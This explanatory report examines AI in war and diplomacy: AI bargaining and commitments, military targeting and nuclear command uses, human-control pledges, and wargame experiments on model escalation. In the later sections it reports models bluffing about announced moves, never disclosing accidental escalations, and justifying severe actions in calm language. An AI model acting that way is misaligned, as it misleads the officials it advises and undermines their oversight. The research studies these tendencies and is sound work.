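Training might make matters worse. Hammond and colleagues warn that a negotiator trained against too few kinds of opponents could be catastrophically overconfident about what a real opponent will accept. They also cite an experiment in which repeated play and self-criticism made language models bargain more aggressively in a simple game. The experiment is weak evidence about diplomacy, but it suggests that practice alone won't necessarily make a system better at avoiding deadlock.

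### How machines could make settlements easier

AI could also help with each of the problems that Fearon described. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt suggests that AI could act as a trusted arms inspector that examines secret information and reveals only what both sides agree to share. In 1904, such an inspector might have told Russia that the Japanese army was better than Russians believed, without revealing Japan's war plan. Inspecting a rival's AI would be harder. AI capabilities are notoriously difficult to measure, as Goldstein notes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a paper about conflict between people and machines rather than between states.

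To make promises credible, Cotton-Barratt imagines treaties in which both sides give an AI arbiter enough authority to enforce the terms. Alternatively, the negotiating systems could read each other's code. Suppose A's program will accept 0.6 if B's code shows that B's program will accept it too, and that A's program will otherwise break off the talks. B can see this in advance, so it gains nothing by writing a greedier program. Each government could also run the other's system on thousands of invented disputes before the real talks began.

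Hammond and colleagues say that such methods could, in theory, reduce the losses caused by mistrust, but that this kind of mutual transparency has no practical applications yet. One difficulty is that a large neural network's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, so reading its code reveals little about what it will do. A government could also show inspectors one system and use another, though cryptographic methods for proving which model produced an answer might help with this. But a reliable way to verify promises would also verify threats, and Schelling's tactic works only if the other side can see the commitment.

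Two governments that used the same model might be less likely to end up in a war neither wants. If A's system predicts that B's will reason exactly as it does, it should also predict that if it binds itself, B's will too. Binding itself would then probably lead to war, worth 0.5 to A, rather than a deal worth 0.68. Some decision theorists think this is a good reason for A not to bind itself. Others would reply that A's choice doesn't cause B's, so A should still bind itself if it can gain an advantage that way.

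AI could also search far more combinations of concessions than diplomats have time to consider. Cotton-Barratt thinks many disputes that look indivisible are just hard to divide.

Even if the negotiators get stuck, governments might be able to limit the damage. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2022) studied safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to negotiators' instructions that leave both sides at least as well off as before, however the bargaining goes. According to Hammond and colleagues, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that in some cases people can guarantee such an improvement by telling their agents to pursue goals that differ from their real ones.

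In the territorial dispute, the two governments could tell their systems to bargain as before, but agree that a deadlock will lead to a 60–40 split instead of a war. A then gets 0.6 from a deadlock instead of 0.5, and B gets 0.4 instead of 0.3. If the systems reach a deal, it is the same deal they would have reached anyway. So neither government can lose from the change, and neither has to predict how likely a deadlock is.

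This works only if the systems keep treating deadlock as being as bad as war. If A's system treated a 60–40 split as the worst outcome, it would never accept less than 0.6, and B's would never concede more. Each government would therefore have to confirm that the other had really told its system to treat deadlock this way. Both sides must also be willing to honour the fallback. Drawing lots with 60–40 odds would give each side the same share on average, but B would have reason to fight if it lost the draw, because it would otherwise get nothing and could expect 0.3 from war.

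### What both cases assume

For AI negotiators to cause an unwanted war, governments would have to let them make binding commitments that no one could override in time. Each side would have to commit before learning of the other's commitment, and at least one commitment would have to involve force. Present systems are a long way from this. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agents with the power to make commitments were not yet widespread. Hammond and colleagues also describe language-model tools for military planning, such as one from the American software company Palantir, but these tools advise people and can't commit a government to anything.

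A milder version needs much less delegation. Schelling noticed that governments often bind themselves with public statements that make any later concession look like appeasement. Two leaders could each ask an AI system what the other side would accept, get an overly optimistic answer, and announce it as their final position. Both would have made the decision themselves, but they could end up stuck like the two programs. This version is less dangerous because they could still back down if they accepted some political damage.

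The hopeful case depends on systems that rival governments both trust, a way to verify which systems are in use, and a means of enforcing the agreements those systems reach. Cotton-Barratt concedes that the world is a long way from trusting AI-mediated treaties, and expects the risk of war to rise before such tools are ready.

Threats may also become practical sooner than treaties, because they require less trust. A government won't give up weapons unless it is fairly sure its rival will keep the bargain. But Schwartz and Horowitz point out that an automated threat could have some effect if its target thinks the system might be real. That is a good reason to restrict what AI systems can commit a state to before anyone has worked out how to use them for peace.

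## How much states have delegated, and what they have promised

No public evidence shows a government letting an AI system start a war or launch a nuclear weapon, though nuclear command remains mostly secret. But several armed forces already rely on AI to sift intelligence, find targets and steer weapons. Officials have confirmed some of these uses, while much of the other information comes from journalists, companies with a commercial interest or an enemy's intelligence service.

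### Intelligence and targeting

The best-documented uses are American. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies, combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors. The United States has used it to pass Ukraine dozens of potential Russian targets a day, according to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a Vox article (Keating, 2026). American officials have also said that their forces made wide use of Maven and Claude, Anthropic's language model, when they bombed Iran in 2026. Those statements don't establish how much anyone relied on the systems' output.

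During that campaign, an American strike on a school in Minab killed at least 175 people, most of them children. Keating writes that it isn't clear whether Claude or Maven played any part. Defense One (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require AI. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed a change at the site and listed the school as a target, and the command running the war apparently didn't check the listing against another agency's mapping data. Defense One concludes that the military was finding targets faster than it could verify them, a problem it says goes back at least to the Vietnam War.

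American forces struck 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of that war, or about 357 a day. If an analyst needed half an hour to verify each one, about 22 people working eight-hour shifts could have checked them all. At two hours each, it would have taken about 90. The US military could find that many analysts, so if Defense One is right, the problem was probably how the command organised the work or how long it was willing to wait. Some targets can't wait, such as a missile launcher that may drive off within minutes, but analysts have time to check a building such as a school.

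Language models are also used in intelligence analysis, as the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo showed. CNN's story on that episode, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), describes officials trying to put AI into nearly every part of military and intelligence work. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to speed this up and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". The top American general in South Korea has told reporters that he regularly consults ChatGPT to help with command decisions.

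The evidence about Venezuela is weaker. Small Wars Journal (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the US military used Claude, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, in the raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro. The mission reportedly used AI-enabled targeting to bomb several sites in Caracas. Anthropic said it could not comment on any specific operation, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

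Israel's best-known system is Lavender, which helped identify Hamas targets during the war in Gaza. Some reports put its error rate at around 10%. The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputes this account and describes the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. If both reported figures were right, an officer approving each name individually could have approved 1,000 in under six hours, including about 100 that were wrong.

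Ukraine has its own system for coordinating artillery fire, nicknamed "Uber for artillery". Ukrainian forces have used such tools to offset the size of Russia's army, while the United States and Israel have mostly used AI against much weaker opponents. None of these wars shows what happens when two equally advanced militaries rely on AI against each other. The closest case is the brief conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Keating thinks it was probably the first between nuclear-armed rivals in which both sides used AI-augmented weapons.

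China's programmes are harder to see. MizarVision, a Chinese company, says that it quickly located American weapons in the Middle East before the Iran war and exposed how US carrier groups refuel. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the company doesn't name its clients or disclose where its data come from, so outsiders can't tell whether the Chinese military uses its work. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, studied the Chinese military's use of generative AI through patents, procurement records and articles by military authors. These sources show what interests Chinese officers and contractors, but Recorded Future warns that they don't necessarily represent official policy. A patent also doesn't show that commanders use the system it describes.

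### Missile defence, drones and cyber operations

States have been most open about delegation in missile defence, where dozens of navies let guns fire at incoming missiles without human approval. The next systems, such as the Golden Dome shield that Donald Trump announced in January 2025, may go further. An orbital interceptor meant to hit a missile while its engines are still burning has only a few minutes to do so, so much of the decision to fire would probably have to be made in advance. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, counts Golden Dome among the ways that nuclear states are investing in deterrence rather than cooperation.

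Some Ukrainian drones steer themselves over the last few hundred metres, after a pilot has picked the target, so that Russian jamming can't stop them. Russia may have delegated the choice of target as well. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said it had examined a Russian drone, the V2U, which could search for and select targets by itself. The claim about the hardware is fairly credible because Ukraine could examine the wreckage, but the wreckage is weaker evidence of how often Russian units let the drone choose. The United States is developing fleets of small, cheap AI-enabled drones to create what planners call a "hellscape" for a Chinese fleet invading Taiwan.

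The clearest account of extensive delegation in cyber operations comes from Anthropic, whose own model was misused. In November 2025 the company reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and their aim was to steal information, not to cause damage. But the same access can be used for sabotage, and the victim may not be able to tell which the intruder intends.

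### Nuclear warning and release

In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help interpret vast streams of data (quoted in Daryl Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association, 2026). The previous commander had said in 2024 that AI could help integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively. Closer integration would add to the entanglement between them that already worries analysts.

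The headquarters that would carry out a nuclear strike uses AI, according to its commander. It is unclear whether the AI helps judge if an attack is under way, because "data streams" could mean maintenance records or the heat signatures that satellites pick up from a launch. It is also unclear which rules apply. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Hirsh in 2025 that, as far as he and his colleagues could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to integrate AI into nuclear command.

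Even less is public about the other nuclear states. The Chinese procurement requests that Peter Singer cites don't mention nuclear decisions, but they are only modest evidence of what China is doing. Russia still has Perimeter, in which a person probably controls the last step. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. That could mean that a machine would launch the strike, or that officers would launch it under standing orders like Eisenhower's.

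### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

One of the few written limits on American military AI came from a supplier, Anthropic, which had a $200 million Pentagon contract. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Keating, it wanted a person to stay involved in life-and-death decisions, while Pentagon officials reportedly wanted to use the software however they wished. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually associated with suppliers that an adversary might exploit.

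Two courts have reached different results because the government made two designations of Anthropic under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

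Neither ruling decided whether the United States may build weapons that choose their own targets, or how much a person must do before one fires. The Pentagon's refusal doesn't prove that it plans to remove human approval, since a military could intend to keep that approval and still object to a private company having a say over its operations. But the outcome so far suggests that a supplier's terms of use are a weak safeguard, because a government that dislikes them can punish the supplier or look for another.

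Defense One also questions how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, framed the issue when he stressed that AI must be reliable enough before anyone uses it to decide on lethal force. If the Minab strike went wrong because a command skipped a check on old data, someone needed to insist on that check, and a more reliable model would not have helped.

### The Hoover Institution's wargame

Officials facing a crisis might keep people in charge even without a contract or law requiring it. In the autumn of 2025, Stanford University's Hoover Institution tested this in a wargame that Keating took part in. Congressional staffers and China specialists in Washington played the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission, who had to advise President Xi Jinping.

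The script is set in May 2026. The United States announces a package of anti-aircraft and anti-ship missiles for Taiwan, and China responds by ordering large exercises. An American carrier arrives with Australian and Japanese forces, and a Chinese maritime militia fires on an American helicopter without killing anyone. An earlier Hoover Institution brief (2023) for a US–China game over Taiwan suggests why an arms package might look so threatening to Beijing. In that game's scenario, Taiwan would need up to 1,000 American advisers and trainers on the island to integrate the new systems.

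The Chinese naval commander then asks to switch on an AI hub that can coordinate the defences of every ship in the area. It can tell friend from foe, choose a response and fire faster than any person could. It has reached 95% accuracy in tests but has never been used in combat. If that means it misjudges one ship or aircraft in 20, it would make about ten mistakes in a strait with 200 of them.

Keating's group turned the hub on but required a person to give the final order to fire. Every other group in the session made the same choice and kept to it however dangerous the crisis became. In the script, the hub malfunctioned a few days later anyway, fired on an American ship and killed some of the crew. American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that Trump was close to formally allying with Taiwan and basing troops there.

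The players' choice fits Singer's view that leaders want to keep control, but the players were American policy specialists, so their choice is weak evidence of what Chinese generals would do. The designers wrote the misfire into the story, so it isn't evidence about real systems. It does illustrate the difference between requiring a person to approve each shot and being able to make sure the machine follows that rule, which official statements tend to blur. The players had chosen the rule but had no way to ensure the machine would follow it. Rebecca Hersman, who once ran the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, told Keating that human control means, at a minimum, that a system "will not exceed the authority that it has been given". By that standard, the Chinese side never had control, even though it had chosen to require human approval.

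### The promises so far

Four of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States, Britain, France and China, have publicly said that people will control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The main declarations, laws and talks are these:

| Date | Who | What it says | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain, France | People will control "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political statement |
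| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | People must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Leaders' statement |
| December 2024 | US Congress, section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's order takes positive human action | Statement of policy in law |
| December 2024 | UN General Assembly | International law applies to military AI; passed by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against | Not binding |
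| November 2025 | UN General Assembly's First Committee | Nuclear-armed states should keep human control of nuclear command systems that use AI; passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions | Not binding |
| September 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Separate written accounts |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi | People should be involved in military decisions that use AI | An American official's spoken account |

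The 2022 statement is broader than the 2024 one. It covers actions that *inform* a decision on nuclear use, so a warning system that assessed an attack without any human check would break it. The 2024 statement covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons", so a president who ordered a strike because of that system's assessment would not break it. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, five years of unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing laid the groundwork for even this narrower promise.

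Section 1638 is the only item in the table with the force of domestic law, but it sets no penalty for violations and assigns no one to check compliance. Most of the nuclear-armed states declined to support the 2025 UN resolution, even though it called for something close to what several of them say they already do. Perry World House observes that governments have readily disavowed the idea of an algorithm launching a nuclear weapon but have not formally committed to renouncing it.

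The September 2026 talks took place during Xi's state visit to Washington. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts. China's account says that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the countries can continue their dialogue and work together to prevent misuse. The American fact sheet says that they will set up a channel for incidents and hold a dialogue, with an exchange by November, on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

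Lonergan points out that none of this comes with enforcement or verification, and suggests judging it as a set of confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. That seems a fair standard. A hotline doesn't limit anyone's weapons, but it would help in a crisis like the one in the Hoover game. China could tell Washington within minutes that its ship had fired by mistake, though Washington might not believe it.

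Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later he said that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

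These would be very different agreements. "Any military decisions" would rule out the automatic guns that both countries' warships probably carry. "Major" operations would leave out almost everything AI does in war today, including a drone picking a tank or a ship's defences firing on an aircraft. A person can also be "involved" without being able to refuse, and the officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name would count as involved.

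A written text might settle this, but the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). On the day of the meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

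The two governments have chances to put it in writing. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says that they agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What the promises leave open

Every statement in the table except the 2022 one could remain true even if machines did most of the work leading up to a nuclear decision. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* welcomes the consensus on human control but argues that it overshadows a harder problem, which is that the use of AI across warning, communications and intelligence may give leaders false confidence in what they are seeing. It recommends that governments examine the nuclear command system and the conventional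 sensors and platforms that feed into it.

The biggest omission from these promises is conventional weapons. Stephen Herzog, of the Middlebury Institute's centre for nonproliferation studies, described one case to Keating. The United States tries to destroy a target in China with a conventionally armed long-range missile, but the launch fails. An AI battle-management system suggests using a submarine just off the Chinese coast instead. This is excellent advice for hitting the target, but it would leave China seconds rather than minutes to work out whether the incoming missile was nuclear. Both governments would still have kept their promises, since no AI would have controlled a nuclear weapon and an American officer could have approved the switch.

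The promises also don't limit how states use AI to find things, such as another state's mobile launchers or its leaders. Keating notes that AI could make it easier to kill a head of state, as happened to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in 2026, and that Kim Jong Un or Vladimir Putin might use nuclear weapons if they feared the same. James Acton, of the Carnegie Endowment, worries that if better AI let the United States quickly win a war over Taiwan, China might feel pressure to use nuclear weapons immediately.

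The nuclear promises are also ambiguous. A leader who turns on a system that will fire automatically if NATO attacks, as in Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys, could say that a person made the decision in advance, with conditions attached. The words "human control over the decision" don't clearly exclude this. Section 1638 is clearer because it refers to positive human action in *carrying out* the president's decision, which suggests that somebody has to act at the time.

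### How anyone could check

Arms control used to depend on counting weapons. Satellites could photograph silos, and inspectors could look at missiles. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, so even this kind of arms control has lapsed for now. Human control is harder to verify because it depends on software and habits. In the Hoover game, a setting determined whether the hub needed human approval to run. An inspector who saw the right setting one day couldn't tell whether it would be the same the next.

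Governments could disclose a good deal without revealing secrets. Most usefully, they could publish which functions in nuclear warning and command use machine learning, and whether officers can see the underlying sensor data without it. Strategic Command could say, for example, whether any trained model helps to classify a launch. A yes or no would reveal little to an adversary but would show the public whether "integral" refers to the warning system or to administrative work.

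For conventional strikes, the important records show how long reviewers had to decide and how often they rejected the system's recommendations. If reviewers rejected none of 1,000 recommendations, either the system would have to be nearly perfect or the reviewers weren't checking them. Auditors could find out which by secretly adding some targets they knew to be wrong.

They wouldn't have to look at everything. Suppose 5% of strikes went ahead without a proper human check. An auditor who examined 60 strikes at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one:

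1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

Congressional committees or a military inspector general could do this with classified records and publish only the result. That would test the promises a government has made to its own public. It would do less to reassure a rival, who would have to trust the auditors and the completeness of the records. China's military answers to the Communist Party, and US officials would give little weight to a finding by its own inspectors.

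Perry World House argues that agreements can keep up with military AI, though many people think the technology changes too fast, because militaries absorb it much more slowly than it develops. Armed forces will spend years working out how to use the systems that an agreement reached now would cover. Much military AI also comes from commercial companies whose standards and testing methods are partly public, so negotiators could refer to those without exposing a secret programme. This argument about commercial standards is more convincing for decision support, where militaries buy versions of commercial models, than for missile warning, where they probably build their own.

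What each government chooses to report through the new incident channel will also offer some evidence. A week before the two countries agreed to set up the channel, the public learned from CNN how close American forces had come to boarding the Chinese ship. If Washington told Beijing about a similar incident now before a journalist did, that would be a better sign than another statement about human control.

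## Whether AI models escalate more than people

If the language models that officers now consult tend to recommend more force than a human adviser would, they could make crises more violent even if people still make every decision. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by putting models in charge of imaginary states. Models have escalated readily in many of these games, sometimes to nuclear war. But the results vary a lot with the rules of the game and the wording of the instructions, and very few experiments have tested people in the same crisis as the models.

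### The first experiments

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2024. One model played eight nations at once over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from opening negotiations to launching a nuclear attack (Elbaum and Panter, 2025, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*). All five models tested escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. GPT-4-Base escalated most, and it was the only one that hadn't been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kinds they prefer.

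In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China wargame that had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and made different choices when the scenario changed. The models in both experiments are now long out of date.

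### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against one another as the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with more warheads and the other with a much bigger army.

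Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its own move and then chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. They picked from 30 options described in words, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number that the models couldn't see, such as 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

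The simulation also included accidents. Once a model made any nuclear move, even a threat, there was a 5–15% chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

Because announcements and actions were separate, Payne could measure bluffing. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At higher levels, it usually went further than it had announced, and its opponents never adjusted. Gemini matched its announcements only half the time.

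Commentators, including League and Dawson, often cite the experiment as showing tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. Payne does report that figure, but it counts every game in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. The rate for each model was lower, at 64% of games for GPT-5.2, 79% for Gemini and 86% for Claude. Payne also gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which could be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

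Even these lower figures may overstate how often nuclear weapons were used. They count every move numbered 450 or above as tactical use, including two types of move that only threaten an attack on the enemy's homeland. Payne mentions three occasions when a model made such a threat and neither side had used a nuclear weapon.

All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model chose it only once. Gemini did so on the fourth turn of a scenario whose briefing said that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would face annihilation. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and several tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. This is some evidence that GPT-5.2 was trying to stop short of all-out war, but escalating that close to it is still very dangerous when accidents are possible.

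In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 options, which ranged from symbolic gestures to surrender, even when losing badly. The mildest move any model made, in about 7% of choices, was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions. The scoring partly explains the lack of concessions, since the side that made the more escalatory move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves. Still, real leaders sometimes back down even when doing so hurts them, as Khrushchev did when he took his missiles out of Cuba in 1962.

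Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The program notified the model responsible and prompted it to consider telling its opponent, but no model ever did. Opponents then took the accidents as deliberate aggression. If AI systems advising governments behaved the same way, a hotline for reporting incidents might go unused in a crisis.

### What deadlines change

GPT-5.2 escalated much more when games had a deadline. In the nine games without one, it was so cautious that it lost every time it faced a rival model, and it reached the tactical nuclear level in only one of its six appearances. In the 12 games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six times out of eight. When it was behind on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Opponents that predicted restraint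 from GPT-5.2's earlier behavior were badly wrong in the games with a deadline.

The deadlines may not explain all of the escalation. Payne points out that they came with particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the scenarios themselves. The scenarios with deadlines included an imminent nuclear attack, a plot to overthrow the government and a winner-take-all contest. A model might have escalated in those situations even with unlimited time.

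*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) isolates the effect with a much simpler experiment, in which models play a two-player game. In each round, each player chooses whether to attack or do nothing. A player does best by attacking while the other does nothing, but both prefer lasting peace to attacking each other. Any attack ends the game. Chupilkin ran 320 games with four models: GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a version of Claude Sonnet and a version of Gemini. Every game was limited to ten rounds, but in most games the players didn't know this.

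| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Two players who could send messages | 42.5% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players told there were exactly ten rounds | 100% |

When the players knew when the game would end, every game ended in war. The reasoning behind this is called backward induction. In the tenth and last round, there is no future cooperation to protect, so both players should attack. Knowing that, they have nothing to gain from holding back in the ninth round either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Sixty of the 80 games with a known end finished in the first round. Claude Sonnet never attacked in the basic version, but all its games ended in war when it knew the length.

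The models weren't necessarily irrational to attack, because standard game theory recommends attacking when both sides know which round is the last. But a leader would want an adviser to notice that following this reasoning leaves both sides worse off. Real crises rarely have a final round that both sides know about, although an ultimatum can create something like one. Messages helped, even though nothing forced the players to keep their word.

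### Asking for advice instead of playing a game

Officials are more likely to ask a model for a recommendation than to let it run a country for 40 turns. In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, ran a test that was closer to asking for advice. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half about crises and the rest about arms control, stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons, and whether a state should build its own. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

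In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that chose one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8% for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Each model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did.

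That looks like a completely different result from Payne's, but some of the gap is arithmetic. His games had about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one in a game would be:

1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47%

A rate of about 9% per choice would be enough to produce at least one instance in 95% of games. So a model that looks safe when it answers one question could still be dangerous if people consulted it repeatedly during a long crisis.

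The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, though even a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give it in all five runs on only about 44% of prompts. More worryingly, on 24% of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, the figure was 42%. Two officials who asked DeepSeek the same question could easily get very different advice, and an official who disliked the first answer could ask again.

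The models' choices depended more on which state they advised than on the added pressure. On average, models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as an option changed the rate by at most about eight percentage points. Some of the differences between states may reflect real policy. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a quarter of the sampled answers for China mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

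The models weren't hawkish on every question. They answered no at least 99% of the time when asked whether a state should try to build nuclear weapons. But a model's restraint in the crisis scenarios didn't predict cooperation elsewhere. Claude was among the less forceful models in those scenarios, but it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models.

Jensen and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so although their results show that GLM chose nuclear threats more often than ERNIE, they don't show whether either did so more often than a general or a diplomat would. The fixed menu of options may also have distorted the answers. In a small follow-up that added "None of the above", models picked it in 19% of crisis answers, often to combine options or attach conditions. Experts who reviewed the models' alternatives thought most were close to an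 option already on the menu.

### How people compare

The most direct recent comparison is *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions that graduate students at American universities had received in four exercises. The exercises concerned the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire, and none was a nuclear crisis. Instructors had rated the severity of each action on a six-point scale.

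Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and the models' increase was somewhat larger. The models' choices matched the students' 25–54% of the time in the first round, depending on the model, and 16–33% in the second. Solopova and colleagues conclude that models' reasoning is similar to people's at first and then diverges.

Much of this drift has two simpler explanations. The wildfire exercise, where models and students agreed most, had only one round, so it raised average agreement only in the first round. The students also discussed the first round's results before making their next choices, while the published prompt has the model choose both rounds for every country in a single answer, so the model apparently never received those results. People choosing without them would probably also have disagreed with the students more in the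 second round.

The models' explanations sounded more peaceful than their choices. About a third of the explanations were mainly about stability and avoiding escalation, even as the actions became more severe. In a more extreme case that Payne observed, GPT-5.2 described a series of nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited". An official who judged a recommendation by how careful it sounded could easily be misled.

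Human experts haven't always been restrained in games either. Most players in the 2023 CSIS games were fairly cautious, but people chose to sink the crewed submarine in RAND's 2020 game. League and Dawson, who analyse military strategy at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, warn that wargames bias players strongly towards action in a way that real life doesn't. A model in a game should therefore be compared with people playing the same game, not with a president in a real crisis. Nobody has published that comparison for Payne's game.

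The historical record looks far more reassuring than his results, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Suppose that leaders have faced 20 crises since then in which nuclear use was a serious possibility. If the chance of nuclear use had been 50% in each crisis, the chance of getting through all 20 without any would be about one in a million. We can therefore be confident that human leaders don't behave in real crises as the models did in these games. But if the chance had been 14% in each crisis, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through all 20, so the record can't show that people are safe.

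Payne suggests two interpretations of the contrast, and both could be true. People may hold back out of fear, which Kennedy and Khrushchev certainly felt in 1962, whereas a model has no cities to lose. Or the taboo against nuclear weapons may look stronger than it is because no crisis has yet put enough pressure on it. Researchers can also compare models with how states usually behave in crises. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) does this for a simulated dispute over Greenland by matching the models' eight possible actions to categories in a database of international crises. That can help with steps such as sanctions or troop movements, but there are no cases of nuclear use to compare with.

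### Is it the model?

One explanation for the escalation is that some models are more aggressive than others because of how their developers trained them. Across all four versions of Chupilkin's experiment, 96% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 33% of Claude Sonnet's. Payne suspects that feedback from human raters made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that a threat of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. GPT-4-Base, which was never trained on such feedback, escalated more than the other models tested with it, which is consistent with this explanation.

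But the models' reputations change from one experiment to the next. Claude was a hawk in Payne's games, the most peaceful model in Chupilkin's, and the only one that never recommended nuclear use to Jensen and colleagues. The versions of Claude differed, which might explain some of this. That excuse isn't available for GPT-5.2, because several studies used the same version. It was too cautious to win any of Payne's open-ended games against other models, yet it launched a nuclear attack at least 93% of the time in every version of an experiment by Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*

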